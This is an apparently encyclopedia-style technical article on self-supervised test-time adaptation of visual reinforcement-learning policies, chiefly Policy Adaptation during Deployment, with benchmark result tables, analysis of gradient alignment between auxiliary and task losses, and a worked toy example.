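# Self-supervised test-time adaptation of visual reinforcement-learning policies

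## Visual policies and what breaks them after deployment

Self-supervised test-time adaptation is a family of methods for robots and simulated agents that act from camera images. Engineers usually train such an agent in one setting, often a simulator, and then run it in another where the lighting, background or camera position is different. The methods keep updating part of the agent's neural network during deployment. They learn from the agent's own images and actions, so they need neither human labels nor rewards. Researchers brought the idea from image recognition to control in 2020, and later systems differ mainly in their training signal and in which part of the network they update.

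### How a policy turns images into actions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, here one camera frame or a short stack of them, and picks an action, such as a small movement of a gripper. A reward function gives each step a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, which is a single attempt at the task. The policy is the function from observations to actions, and training adjusts its weights to increase the return.

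Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, trained a policy in simulation to push a yellow cube onto a red disc with a robot arm, then ran it on a real arm with only the image from an uncalibrated camera as input. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, used a similar simulated task with episodes of 50 steps. Each step with the cube on the disc earned a reward of 1, and a small penalty grew with the cube's distance from the disc.

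Adaptation methods treat the policy network as two parts in sequence. The encoder $F$ turns the observation $o_t$ into latent features $z_t$, a more compact set of numbers, and the policy head $\pi$ turns those features into an action:

$$z_t = F(o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid z_t).$$

Encoders vary widely in how compact their features are. In the simulated control tasks of Hansen and colleagues, an encoder of eight convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image) reduces three cropped colour frames, or 63,504 numbers, to 14,112. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) used an encoder that outputs 50 numbers. The designer chooses where to divide the network into encoder and head. Reward shapes both parts during training, so the head comes to depend on the particular way the encoder happens to represent images.

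When the same arm operates under coloured, moving lights, the pixels change even if the cube, disc and gripper are where they were in some training episode and the correct push is the same. The encoder therefore outputs features unlike those the head was trained on. A feature that used to follow the left edge of the cube might now follow the edge of a patch of light. The head would still compute an action from it, but one suited to a cube somewhere else.

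A visual shift is a change in how the scene looks while the task stays the same. Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021) formalize this in *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*. Training and deployment share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards, and differ only in the observations those states produce.

On the real arm, a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, completed 22 of 25 pushes (88%) under ordinary conditions and 15 of 25 (60%) under disco lights. The drop is sizeable, but 25 runs per condition are too few to measure it precisely. The success rate also fell to 60% with a patterned tablecloth, but the cloth increases friction too, so the visual change may not account for the whole drop.

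Yoneda and colleagues saw a starker failure on another arm, whose task was to reach for a red disc. They first ran the policy zero-shot, with no update after its training in simulation. It repeatedly moved the gripper to an edge of the table, wherever the disc lay, and succeeded in 3 of 20 episodes. Wrong features can therefore produce steady movement unrelated to the target, as well as erratic movement.

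Some failures after deployment start in training. Hansen and Wang found that their baseline agents tended to rely on cues such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in the training scene but be missing later. A common remedy is domain randomization, training on many randomly varied renderings so that the policy tolerates variation. However, engineers have to guess the variation beforehand, and wider randomization makes learning harder and less stable. Test-time adaptation avoids this guess by updating the policy's weights on the scene the robot encounters.

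### What data remain without reward

More reinforcement learning could repair a policy in new surroundings, but it needs a reward, which is usually available only in the simulator. A simulator stores the exact positions of the cube and disc, so the distance between them is easy to compute. On a real table, somebody would have to install a tracking system or judge each attempt by eye. In *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment*, a plain-language account of the 2020 method, Hansen and Wang (2021) argue that neither human feedback nor such careful engineering scales. Experimenters record returns and success rates to compare methods, but the policy never receives them.

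The deployed robot still produces a stream of triples $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$: an image, the command the robot issued, and the next image. A self-supervised loss turns this stream into a training objective by withholding part of the data and scoring a prediction of it from the rest. This loss is called auxiliary because it is used alongside the reward objective during training. A small extra network, the auxiliary head, predicts the withheld part from the encoder's latent features, and the gradient of the prediction error passes back through the head into the encoder.

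An inverse dynamics model $C_{\text{inv}}$ predicts the action from the features before and after it. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted command and the one the robot really issued:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lVert C_{\text{inv}}(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2 .$$

If the gripper has moved a centimetre to the left between two frames, the model should output a leftward command. Should the encoder confuse the gripper with a moving patch of light, the prediction comes out wrong, and the error gives a direction in which to change the encoder. (Where the robot chooses from a short list of actions, cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the right option a low probability, replaces the squared error.)

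A forward dynamics model $C_{\text{fwd}}$ goes the other way. It takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features:

$$L_{\text{fwd}} = \lVert C_{\text{fwd}}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

### Constant-feature collapse

The inverse model has to match $a_t$, a recorded command that does not depend on the encoder, while the forward model has to match $z_{t+1}$, which the encoder itself produces. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector $c$ and the forward model outputs $c$ for every action, the loss is zero on every transition, but the features contain no information about the cube, gripper or disc. A policy head given these features would respond identically to every scene. Hansen and colleagues describe this collapse in a footnote and say they use the inverse model because it has no such trivial solution.

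They offer no proof, but a short one is available. With constant features the input to the inverse model is always the pair $(c, c)$, so its output is one fixed action $b$. The best choice for $b$ is the average action, and the loss that remains is the variance of the actions:

$$\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b - a_t \rVert^2 = \operatorname{Var}(a_t).$$

This stays above zero as long as the robot's commands vary, and an encoder that tracks the gripper can do better. The argument does not hold for an arm that keeps issuing the same command, like the one at the table's edge, because its actions have almost no variance and constant features then do nearly as well as any others.

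The inverse loss also does not preserve everything the task needs. If the gripper's displacement between two frames is enough to infer the command, an encoder can drop the red disc from its features without raising the inverse loss, and the policy head then receives no information about its target. Whether a step on the loss helps the task therefore depends on how its gradient relates to the gradient of the reward objective.

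During training, the reward objective discourages collapse. Hansen and Wang make this point about a related loss, which pulls the features of an altered image towards those of the original. Constant features would minimize that loss, but they would leave the policy with no information from which to earn reward. After deployment there is no reward objective, so this protection is lost.

There are still ways to use a forward model. Predicting the pixels of the next image removes the constant solution, because the target again comes from outside the encoder. Hansen and colleagues judged that task extremely hard because of the uncertainty in pixels, and under disco lights the model would have to predict the lights. Yoneda and colleagues fit the forward model to features from the training scene, then freeze it while they update the encoder, so the forward model can no longer learn to output $c$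 for every action.

### The origin of test-time training

Test-time training, which updates a network on its own test inputs, comes from image recognition. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a classifier both to name the object in a photograph and to identify whether the photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels, so it remains available at test time. For each test image, the standard version takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, classifies the image and then discards the update; the online version takes one step per image and keeps it. On a benchmark of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, the online version often improved by more than 10% on the same jointly trained network without updates and never did worse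 by more than 0.2%. Joint training alone lowered the error on clean images from 8.9% to 8.1%, so a fair test of adaptation needs a baseline trained with the auxiliary loss but not updated afterwards. The gains were uneven on video frames, where accuracy rose from 15.5% to 22.4% for dogs but did not change for cars. The researchers also shuffled the test images before the online runs. A robot cannot shuffle its images, because they arrive in order, each much like the last, and its own actions determine what it sees next. Hansen and colleagues applied the method in this setting in 2020, mostly with inverse dynamics in place of rotation.

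### The shared test beds

Most results in this field come from simulation. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) is a set of continuous control tasks that all give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum return is 1,000. *dm_control* (2020), which documents the software, describes any score below 800 as certainly sub-optimal. In the walker tasks, a flat two-legged figure has to stand or walk. The cheetah earns reward in proportion to its running speed, up to 10 metres per second. In cart-pole, the agent swings up or balances a pole on a moving cart; in finger-spin, it turns a hinged body with a single finger; in reacher, it touches a target with a two-link arm; and in ball-in-cup, it earns reward only when the ball is in the cup. By default the suite supplies numerical measurements of the body, which experimenters replace with rendered images. *V-Simba*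 (2026) calls the suite a standard benchmark but leaves out its easy group of tasks as too easy, a judgement that applies to learning on unaltered images.

Hansen and colleagues trained plain SAC agents in the normal scene and then tested them, without updates, on 100 random colourings of background, foreground and body. They also trained a "blind" agent whose only input is its own previous actions. Its score indicates how much of the return a policy can collect without visual input.

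| Task | Training scene | Random colours | Blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 847 | 414 | 235 |
| Cartpole, balance | 978 | 857 | 646 |
| Finger, spin | 809 | 626 | 3 |
| Cheetah, run | 387 | 154 | 264 |
| Reacher, easy | 264 | 163 | 107 |

The walker agent's return falls by half when the colours change. The cheetah agent does worse with changed colours than the blind one does, so shifted images can be more harmful than no images, although scores vary a good deal between training runs. Some agents were already poor in their own training scene, where plain SAC averaged below 800 on four of the study's nine tasks. On reacher, the clean score is 264 out of 1,000, so an adapted policy that recovers it fully is still poor.

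The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang introduced in 2020, standardizes the visual changes so that different groups can compare results. Agents train in one unaltered scene and face four test sets. Two randomize the colours of the background, floor and body, one mildly and the other strongly. The other two put natural videos behind the agent. The easy video set replaces only the sky, while the hard one replaces the entire background. An SAC agent trained with random cropping of its images scored 606 on walker-walk with the easy videos and 56 with the hard ones. Hansen and Wang attribute the gap to the kind of reliance on incidental cues described above.

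The Distracting Control Suite of Stone and colleagues moves the camera, which the sets of colours and videos do not. It varies camera pose, object colours and video backgrounds without changing the physics, either once per episode (static) or continuously within it (dynamic). Each distraction has an intensity scale from 0 to 1. The best agents trained without distractions lost half of their score at a camera intensity of 0.2, which by the suite's formulas means angles of up to 18 degrees and distances between 0.9 and 1.3 times the original. They lost the same share at a colour intensity of 0.6, and before a background video made up a tenth of the blended image.

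Combined visual changes lower scores more than their separate effects would suggest, even for agents trained with distractions. In one dynamic test at medium difficulty, an agent kept 52% of its score under camera changes, 91% under colour changes and 83% under new backgrounds. If these effects simply multiplied, it would have kept 39% with all three changes together, but it kept 13%.

Yoneda and colleagues used a modified version of this suite, and their results differ from the original ones. They apply one kind of distraction at a time and keep it fixed across episodes so that an agent has time to adapt. They also redefine intensity as the distance from the normal scene. Without updates, an agent's average return over nine tasks fell from 835 to 213 with new backgrounds, 230 with new colours and 319 with a moved camera, all at full intensity. Colour was the mildest change in the original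 suite, but here it lowered returns more than moving the camera did. This is probably because an intensity of 1 now guarantees a large change, whereas the original suite drew changes at random from a range that included small ones.

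## Policy adaptation during deployment: the method and its results in control

Hansen and colleagues proposed Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD) in 2020 to recover some of the return that agents lose under a visual shift, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. A PAD agent learns an auxiliary task alongside the control task. After deployment it keeps learning the auxiliary task, which updates the encoder that both tasks share. PAD works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy by gradient descent. The auxiliary task is inverse dynamics for motor control, and the rotation task from image recognition for a maze-navigation game.

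### Training with two objectives

The network has three sets of weights: $\theta_e$ for the encoder, $\theta_a$ for the policy head and $\theta_s$ for the auxiliary head. Training in the simulator minimizes a sum of two terms:

$$J + \alpha L .$$

Here $J$ is the reinforcement-learning objective, written as a loss, so that lowering it raises the return. $L$ is the inverse dynamics loss, and the positive constant $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. The weights $\theta_a$ affect only $J$, and $\theta_s$ only $L$. The encoder affects both terms, so its gradient is

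$$\nabla_{\theta_e} J + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_e} L .$$

Training therefore favours features that help the agent both earn reward and identify its actions. By the end of training, the auxiliary head predicts actions well in the training scene, so a jump in prediction error after deployment is probably caused by a change in the images or the physics.

In the control experiments, the two heads had the same architecture, with three convolutional layers and four fully connected layers. The reinforcement-learning algorithm was SAC, which learns from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, so a training batch mixes many body positions and actions.

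### The deployment loop

After deployment the agent can no longer compute $J$, but it can still compute $L$. At every time step $t$ it does the following:

1. It carries out the previous action $a_{t-1}$ and receives a new observation $o_t$.
2. It builds a batch of 32 random crops from this latest observation. In the simulated control tasks the frames measure 100 by 100 pixels and the crops 84 by 84, with the same cropping window for every frame in a stack.
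3. It predicts $a_{t-1}$ from the features before and after the action, and takes one gradient step on the encoder and the auxiliary head.
4. It passes $o_t$ through the updated encoder, and the unchanged policy head chooses the next action $a_t$.

With $\eta$ for the size of the step, the updates are

$$\theta_e(t) = \theta_e(t-1) - \eta \nabla_{\theta_e} L, \qquad \theta_s(t) = \theta_s(t-1) - \eta \nabla_{\theta_s} L,$$

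and the action comes from the new encoder weights and the old head:

$$a_t \sim \pi\big(a \mid F(o_t;\, \theta_e(t));\, \theta_a\big).$$

At each time step, the agent takes a gradient step on the current image to update the encoder, then uses the updated features to choose an action. These updates accumulate until the episode ends, and the next episode starts again from the weights learned in training. The agent can't adapt to the new scene before evaluation begins, so its return includes the early steps, when the encoder has hardly changed.

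Under disco lights, for instance, the updates should make the encoder's features depend more on the gripper and less on the drifting patches of light. The head that outputs the pushing actions stays fixed, but its input features are then closer to those it was trained on.

This loop does not measure whether the cube is getting nearer to the disc. In their plain-language account, Hansen and colleagues say the method assumes that the gradients of the auxiliary loss are sufficiently correlated with those of the reinforcement-learning objective.

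All 32 crops in the batch come from the same moment, so they have the same target action. A single update can lower the loss just by shifting every prediction towards that action, whatever the images contain. The updates must cover many steps with different actions before the loss rewards features that distinguish one movement from another.

### Returns with changed colours

Hansen and colleagues tested PAD on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. For each task and method, they trained ten agents with different random seeds and evaluated them from 100 random starting states. They compared PAD with plain SAC, SAC with domain randomization, and SAC trained jointly with inverse dynamics but not updated after training. They measured the effect of adaptation against the last of these.

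The domain-randomization agents trained on a fixed set of 100 colourings. These came from the same distribution as the test colours but with less variance, because training on the full test distribution did not converge. The table gives the average return on the randomized colours and the standard deviation across the ten seeds.

| Task | SAC | SAC with domain randomization | SAC with inverse dynamics, no updates | PAD |
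|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 414 ± 74 | 594 ± 104 | 406 ± 29 | 468 ± 47 |
| Walker, stand | 719 ± 74 | 715 ± 96 | 743 ± 37 | 797 ± 46 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 592 ± 50 | 647 ± 48 | 585 ± 73 | 630 ± 63 |
| Cartpole, balance | 857 ± 60 | 867 ± 37 | 835 ± 40 | 848 ± 29 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 411 ± 183 | 470 ± 252 | 471 ± 75 | 563 ± 50 |
| Finger, spin | 626 ± 163 | 465 ± 314 | 757 ± 62 | 803 ± 72 |
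| Finger, turn (easy) | 270 ± 43 | 167 ± 26 | 283 ± 51 | 304 ± 46 |
| Cheetah, run | 154 ± 41 | 145 ± 29 | 121 ± 38 | 159 ± 28 |
| Reacher, easy | 163 ± 45 | 105 ± 37 | 201 ± 32 | 214 ± 44 |

Adaptation raised the average return on every task. Across all nine tasks, the mean return was 489 without updates and 532 with them, a gain of about 9%. Plain SAC averaged 467, so joint training accounts for about a third of PAD's advantage over SAC and adaptation for the rest.

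Many of the gains are small compared with the differences between seeds. On cartpole (both tasks), finger (both tasks) and reacher, the gain from adaptation is smaller than the standard deviation of either group. On walker (both tasks) and ball-in-cup it is larger than both, and on cheetah it equals the larger of the two. This comparison somewhat understates the evidence for PAD. Adaptation starts from agents that have already been jointly trained, so a modest but consistent improvement in each agent could be real even if the agents differ widely from one another. The published averages do not show whether the improvement was consistent, because they leave out the change in each agent. All nine averages rose, which is some evidence that adaptation helps. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of nine rises would be 1 in 512.

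PAD's gains also do not always restore the performance seen in the training scene. On walker-walk, PAD scores 468, little more than half of the 847 that plain SAC scored in the training scene. The adapted cheetah agent scores 159, still below the blind agent's 264. On finger-spin, PAD scores 803, close to plain SAC's 809 in the training scene.

Domain randomization did better than PAD on three tasks. Its lead was large on walker-walk (594 against 468), but under 20 points and well within the spread on the two cartpole tasks. The walker-walk result shows that randomization can work well when engineers correctly guess the kind of variation. However, the randomized agents averaged 464 over the nine tasks, about the same as plain SAC, even though their training colours overlapped substantially with the test colours. Their scores also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 314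 on finger-spin.

### Videos and distracting objects

Of the other two sets of simulated tests, one put natural videos behind the agent and the other scattered coloured shapes around the scene that made no physical contact with anything. For each test, the researchers left out tasks that did not suit it, such as those with no background to replace.

| Task | Videos, no updates | Videos, PAD | Objects, no updates | Objects, PAD |
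|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 694 ± 85 | 717 ± 79 | – | – |
| Walker, stand | 902 ± 51 | 935 ± 20 | – | – |
| Cartpole, swing up | 487 ± 90 | 521 ± 76 | 776 ± 58 | 771 ± 64 |
| Cartpole, balance | 691 ± 76 | 687 ± 58 | 964 ± 26 | 960 ± 29 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 362 ± 69 | 436 ± 55 | 482 ± 128 | 545 ± 173 |
| Finger, spin | 605 ± 61 | 691 ± 80 | 836 ± 62 | 867 ± 72 |
| Finger, turn (easy) | 355 ± 110 | 362 ± 101 | 326 ± 101 | 347 ± 48 |
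| Cheetah, run | 164 ± 42 | 206 ± 34 | – | – |

A video keeps changing, so the encoder has to keep adapting. PAD still raised the average return on seven of the eight tasks. The gain exceeded the spread between seeds on ball-in-cup and finger-spin, and matched the larger spread on cheetah. It was only 7 points on finger-turn, and the return fell by 4 on cartpole-balance.

On the videos, domain randomization scored below plain SAC on five of the eight tasks. Hansen and colleagues suspect that random colours do not cover the image statistics of natural video. On finger-spin, PAD's return is about twice that of the randomized agents (691 against 338), but adaptation accounts for only 86 points of the difference. Plain SAC already scored 447 on this task, and joint training raised that to 605.

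With distracting objects, adaptation made little difference. On all five tasks, it changed the return by less than the spread between seeds, and the return fell slightly on both cartpole tasks. Plain SAC already scored 815 and 969 on these two, so the objects had probably done little harm. On ball-in-cup, PAD scored 545 and plain SAC 177, but 305 of the 368 points between them came from joint training.

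Hansen and colleagues had expected joint training to help agents resist distraction. Objects that do not move with the agent's actions are useless for predicting those actions, so an encoder trained on inverse dynamics is less likely to represent them. A simpler explanation is that joint training produces better agents in any scene. In *Invariance Through Inference*, Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021) retrained both kinds of agent and scored them in the unaltered scene. On ball-in-cup, plain SAC scored 452 and SAC with inverse dynamics scored 999. Some of the apparent resistance to distraction may therefore come from being better at the task. When the same group tested PAD's updates under stronger visual changes, the gains were small.

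### The robot arm

The physical experiments used a Kinova Gen3 arm for the cube-pushing task and a reach task, in which the arm only had to move to the red disc. The policy saw one camera frame at a time and moved the gripper in a horizontal plane at fixed height. Hansen and colleagues did not try to match the camera, lighting, masses or friction to the simulator. They ran each method 25 times per setting, across five goal positions.

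| Real robot, success rate | SAC | SAC with domain randomization | SAC with inverse dynamics, no updates | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, ordinary scene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, tablecloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Push, ordinary scene | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Push, tablecloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Push, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

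Adaptation helped most on the tablecloth, where successes out of 25 rose from 14 to 20 in reaching and from 16 to 22 in pushing. Either gain could be due to chance, since by Fisher's exact test a gap of six or more between the two sets of runs would occur about one time in ten if adaptation had no effect. Under disco lights, successes rose from 22 to 23 in reaching and from 18 to 21 in pushing.

The results are more convincing when the six settings are combined. The arm succeeded in 118 of 150 runs without updates and in 136 of 150 with PAD. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large if the runs were fully independent, but each setting reuses the same five goals, so the evidence is a little weaker than that. Still, PAD improved the success rate in five settings, and the sixth was already at 100%.

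How much of the improvement comes from joint training and how much from test-time updates also varies here. On the tablecloth, plain SAC made 15 successful pushes, joint training added one, and the updates added six more. Under disco lights, joint training and the updates each added three successful pushes. Domain randomization matched PAD's 80% success rate for reaching on the tablecloth but helped much less with pushing.

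### Changed dynamics

The tablecloth increases friction as well as changing the image, and the robot differs from the simulator in other physical ways. Hansen and colleagues therefore returned to the simulated push task to study dynamics separately. They changed the object's properties (mass, size and friction), the arm's mounting position, and the gripper's speed, first one group at a time and then all together. Each result comes from 50 configurations.

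| Simulated push, success rate | SAC | SAC with domain randomization | SAC with inverse dynamics, no updates | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 66% | 64% | 72% | 82% |
| Mount position | 68% | 58% | 86% | 84% |
| Gripper velocity | 70% | 68% | 70% | 78% |
| All combined | 56% | 50% | 48% | 76% |

With all the changes combined, PAD raised successes from 24 to 38 out of 50, the clearest result in the robot experiments. The evidence from each change alone was weaker, with five more successes for the object, four more for velocity and one fewer for the mount position. Joint training alone helped most when the mount was moved, raising the success rate from 68% with plain SAC to 86%.

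Hansen and colleagues argue that adapting the image encoder can help with changed physics because inverse dynamics connects observations directly to actions, so its error also reflects differences in how the world responds. If a gripper moves half as far per command as it did in training, the auxiliary head predicts a weaker command than the robot issued. Adaptation can reduce this error by making the encoder exaggerate movement in its features. Whether the policy head then pushes better depends on how it uses those features, which the loss does not control. The test also changes the images, since a larger cube or a shifted arm looks different to the camera, so some of the gain may come from correcting for those visual differences.

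Across the whole study, PAD improved generalization in 31 of 36 environments. This total includes the maze results, and any rise in the average counts as an improvement, whether it is 7 points of return on finger-turn or 28 percentage points on the combined dynamics test.

### Where the gain comes from

Hansen and colleagues tested whether the agent benefits from accumulating updates by running a version that discards them. This version takes a gradient step on the current observation, acts, and then restores the trained weights, much as the standard version of test-time training does with photographs. On the randomized colours, it averaged 497 over the nine tasks, compared with 489 for no updates and 532 for ordinary PAD. Resetting the weights after each step therefore gave less than a fifth of PAD's average gain.

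On walker-walk, the version of PAD that discards its updates kept more than half of the benefit, with a return of 441, compared with 406 without adaptation and 468 with ordinary PAD. On cartpole-balance, it lowered the return from 835 to 796, while ordinary PAD raised it to 848. It scored higher than ordinary PAD on finger-turn and reacher, by 17 and 27 points, but neither difference is larger than the spread of PAD's own scores.

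Hansen and colleagues expected accumulation to help because successive observations are highly correlated, so a step that suits one frame will usually suit the next, and small corrections add up. Accumulation may also help because each batch has only one target action, so the encoder learns about only one movement per step. Both explanations fit the finding that PAD's relative advantage in reward grew over time on the randomized colours.

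The researchers also tried keeping the auxiliary head fixed during deployment, and the difference was negligible. The choice could have mattered a good deal, because a head that is free to change can reduce some of the error by itself and leave the encoder's features as they were, in which case the policy would gain nothing. They updated both the head and the encoder because the gradient has to pass through the head to reach the encoder anyway, so updating the head adds little computation.

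A robot may not know whether its surroundings have changed, so a method that damages a working policy would be risky to leave switched on. Hansen and colleagues ran PAD in the unmodified training scene and found the returns virtually unchanged. They attribute this to the agent having already learned the auxiliary task there, so that further training on the same kind of data has little effect. The result is reassuring for a robot whose scene stays the same, but it is weaker evidence about an unfamiliar scene, where the auxiliary loss is high and the updates are correspondingly large. The closest test of that case in these experiments is cartpole with videos and objects, where PAD reduced returns by no more than 5 points.

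Updating the encoder may help little when the test environment looks familiar. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and use it to improve their behaviour. Each test episode placed the agent in a maze with a new layout but a familiar general look. They froze the encoder to preserve its learned features and updated the policy and the parts of the model that predict what happens next. Freezing the encoder saved a good deal of computation and did not reduce performance. Their agents also continued to learn from rewards during the test, which a PAD agent cannot do.

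## When a step on the auxiliary loss helps the task

A PAD update can help only if the gradient of the auxiliary loss points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the task loss. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this condition for test-time training. The condition is easy to derive, but a deployed agent cannot check it.

### The gradient condition

Let $J$ be the task loss, such as the negative of the expected return, and $L$ the auxiliary loss, both as functions of the encoder weights $\theta$. Their gradients are $g_m = \nabla J(\theta)$ for the main task and $g_s = \nabla L(\theta)$ for the self-supervised one. Suppose that $J$ is smooth with constant $\beta$, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move. An auxiliary step of size $\eta$ then satisfies

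$$J(\theta - \eta g_s) \le J(\theta) - \eta\, g_m \cdot g_s + \frac{\beta \eta^2}{2} \lVert g_s \rVert^2 .$$

The term with the inner product is the improvement that the slope predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can take away. The step is certain to lower the task loss if

$$0 < \eta < \frac{2\, g_m \cdot g_s}{\beta \lVert g_s \rVert^2} .$$

No step size meets this condition unless the inner product is positive, so the angle $\varphi$ between the gradients has to be below 90 degrees. The best step under this bound is half the limit, and it guarantees a drop in the task loss of

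$$\frac{(g_m \cdot g_s)^2}{2\beta \lVert g_s \rVert^2} = \cos^2\!\varphi \; \frac{\lVert g_m \rVert^2}{2\beta} .$$

The last fraction is the drop that the same bound guarantees for a step along the task gradient. The bound guarantees a quarter of that drop when the auxiliary gradient is at 60 degrees to the task gradient, and about 1% of it when the angle is 84 degrees.

Sun and colleagues prove a theorem for a fixed step size, assuming that the task loss is convex and $\beta$-smooth and that both gradients have norm at most $G$. On every test example where $g_m \cdot g_s > \epsilon$, for some positive $\epsilon$, one auxiliary step of size $\eta = \epsilon / (\beta G^2)$ lowers the task loss. This follows from the bound above, because the assumptions keep $\eta$ below half the limit. Smoothness and the gradient bound are enough for this result, and convexity adds a converse. If the inner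 product is negative, an auxiliary step of any size raises the task loss, because a convex function lies above its tangents. Without convexity, this is certain only for sufficiently small steps.

Sun and colleagues also work through a small linear network with a shared encoder $A$, a task head $p$ and an auxiliary head $q$. For an input $x$ with prediction errors $e_m$ on the task and $e_s$ on the auxiliary problem, the inner product of the gradients is

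$$g_m \cdot g_s = e_m\, e_s\, (p \cdot q)\, \lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

The inner product of the task and auxiliary gradients is positive if the two predictions are both too high or both too low and the two heads' weight vectors point in similar directions. One auxiliary step of the right size would then remove the task error, but calculating that size requires the unknown task label.

For deep image classifiers, which are not convex, the group measured the inner product using the labels. Across 75 test sets, it correlated with the reduction in test error at 0.93 for the standard version of test-time training and 0.89 for the online version. The condition therefore seems to matter well outside the theorem's assumptions. However, some of the correlation may come from differences in how badly the images were corrupted. The test sets cover five severities of each corruption, and more severe corruption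 probably produces larger gradients, which increase the inner product, and leaves more errors to correct.

### Why a deployed agent cannot check it

The agent can't compute $g_m$ without rewards from the new scene, but it can measure its auxiliary loss. In preliminary trials, Sun and colleagues saved computation by updating only on images where this loss was high. Roughly 80% of the images fell below their threshold, and the other 20% contained most of the misclassified ones. A high loss can thus indicate that something is wrong, but the agent can't tell from it whether an auxiliary step will help.

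A low auxiliary loss also doesn't guarantee that a step will help the task. On video frames of airplanes, test-time training left accuracy unchanged at 70.2%. Most of the frames that Sun and colleagues inspected had black margins on two sides, so the network could predict the rotation from the margins alone. Other frames showed a plane in open sky, where even a person often cannot tell whether the image is rotated.

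Joint training does not settle the matter. If training has converged on $J + \alpha L$, the encoder's gradient is zero on average in the training scene, so

$$g_m = -\alpha g_s, \qquad g_m \cdot g_s = -\alpha \lVert g_s \rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

Once the agent has converged, the two average gradients either vanish or point in opposite directions, so further auxiliary steps in the training scene cannot help the task on average. At best, $g_s$ is close to zero and the steps have little effect, which fits PAD's virtually unchanged returns there. For auxiliary steps to help systematically, the shift must disturb the features in a way that harms both predictions and that one correction would repair.

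Gradients on individual inputs can still align when their averages do not. Sun and colleagues found that updates lowered the error on clean photographs from 8.1% to 7.9%. To explain gains on familiar data, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specialization after Generalization* that large general-purpose models are still too small for everything they have to represent, and that training at test time concentrates their capacity on the concepts relevant to the current input. A policy that has learned one task in one scene is less likely to be short of capacity.

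In a network with many weights, two unrelated gradients will be almost perpendicular. The cosine between random directions in $n$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.001 for a million weights. *T3R* (2026), a method for networks that process graphs, suggests that this near-orthogonality and interference between the tasks may explain why their affinity improves slowly, if at all, in ordinary joint training. It adds rotation matrices to the layers of both heads to align the gradients. At test time, it redirects the auxiliary gradient and uses it in place of the missing task gradient. This substitute contains no new information about the task, so it depends on the gradients staying aligned after the shift.

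*CTA* (2025) tries to avoid the conflict in image classification by training two identical models separately, one on labels and one on a self-supervised task. It then trains the self-supervised model to match the features of the frozen supervised one. The aligned model was more accurate and more robust than the supervised encoder, which suggests that conflict during joint training is avoidable. However, the alignment takes place before deployment.

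*Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) gives a more exact result for simplified transformers with linear attention. It derives the best size for a single gradient step and the resulting improvement, which depends on how well the pretrained weights align with the parameters of the new task. Those parameters are again unknown in deployment.

The condition is harder to apply in control. Because a policy's actions determine its later images, the task gradient must account for all later consequences of an update, while PAD computes its auxiliary gradient from one transition at a time. Noise in that gradient also reduces the safe step size. If $g_s$ varies between transitions, the step-size bound for the expected task loss has the average of $g_s$ in the numerator and the average of $\lVert g_s \rVert^2$ in the denominator, and noise increases only the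 denominator. The return is also not always smooth in the weights, since a small change in an action can decide whether the ball lands in the cup.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses an imaginary agent on a line, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Its position is $x$, its camera image is the single number $o$, and its encoder has one weight $w$:

$$o = x, \qquad z = w\,o, \qquad a = 1 - z, \qquad x' = x + a .$$

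After training, $w = 1$, and the agent does the task, which is to move to $x = 1$ and stop there. The inverse model predicts the action from the change in the feature, $\hat a = v\,(z' - z)$. After training, $v = 1$ and the prediction is always correct. The policy head $a = 1 - z$ stays fixed throughout.

We assume that small random variations keep the actions from settling at zero, because a stationary agent with $a = 0$ would have zero auxiliary loss for any $w$ and could learn nothing. The stopping points below do not include these variations.

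When the light halves the image, $o = x/2$, and the agent initially stops at $x = 2$, where $z = 1$. A command $a$ changes the feature by only $wa/2$, so the auxiliary loss is $(w/2 - 1)^2$ times the mean squared action. Gradient descent on $w$ alone leads to $w = 2$, and the agent again stops at 1. If the task loss is the squared distance between the stopping point and 1, it equals $(2/w - 1)^2$. Both losses fall as $w$ rises from 1 to 2, so the inner product of their gradients is positive until $w$ reaches 2.

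**The same light, with both weights free.** The loss is now zero whenever $vw = 2$. Both weights start at 1 and receive equal gradients, so they rise together to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The inverse model is right again, but the agent stops at $2/w \approx 1.41$. The full correction is a factor of 2, but a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ is in the auxiliary head, where it doesn't help the policy head. In PAD's experiments, freezing the auxiliary head made a negligible difference, so larger networks do not necessarily split the correction this way.

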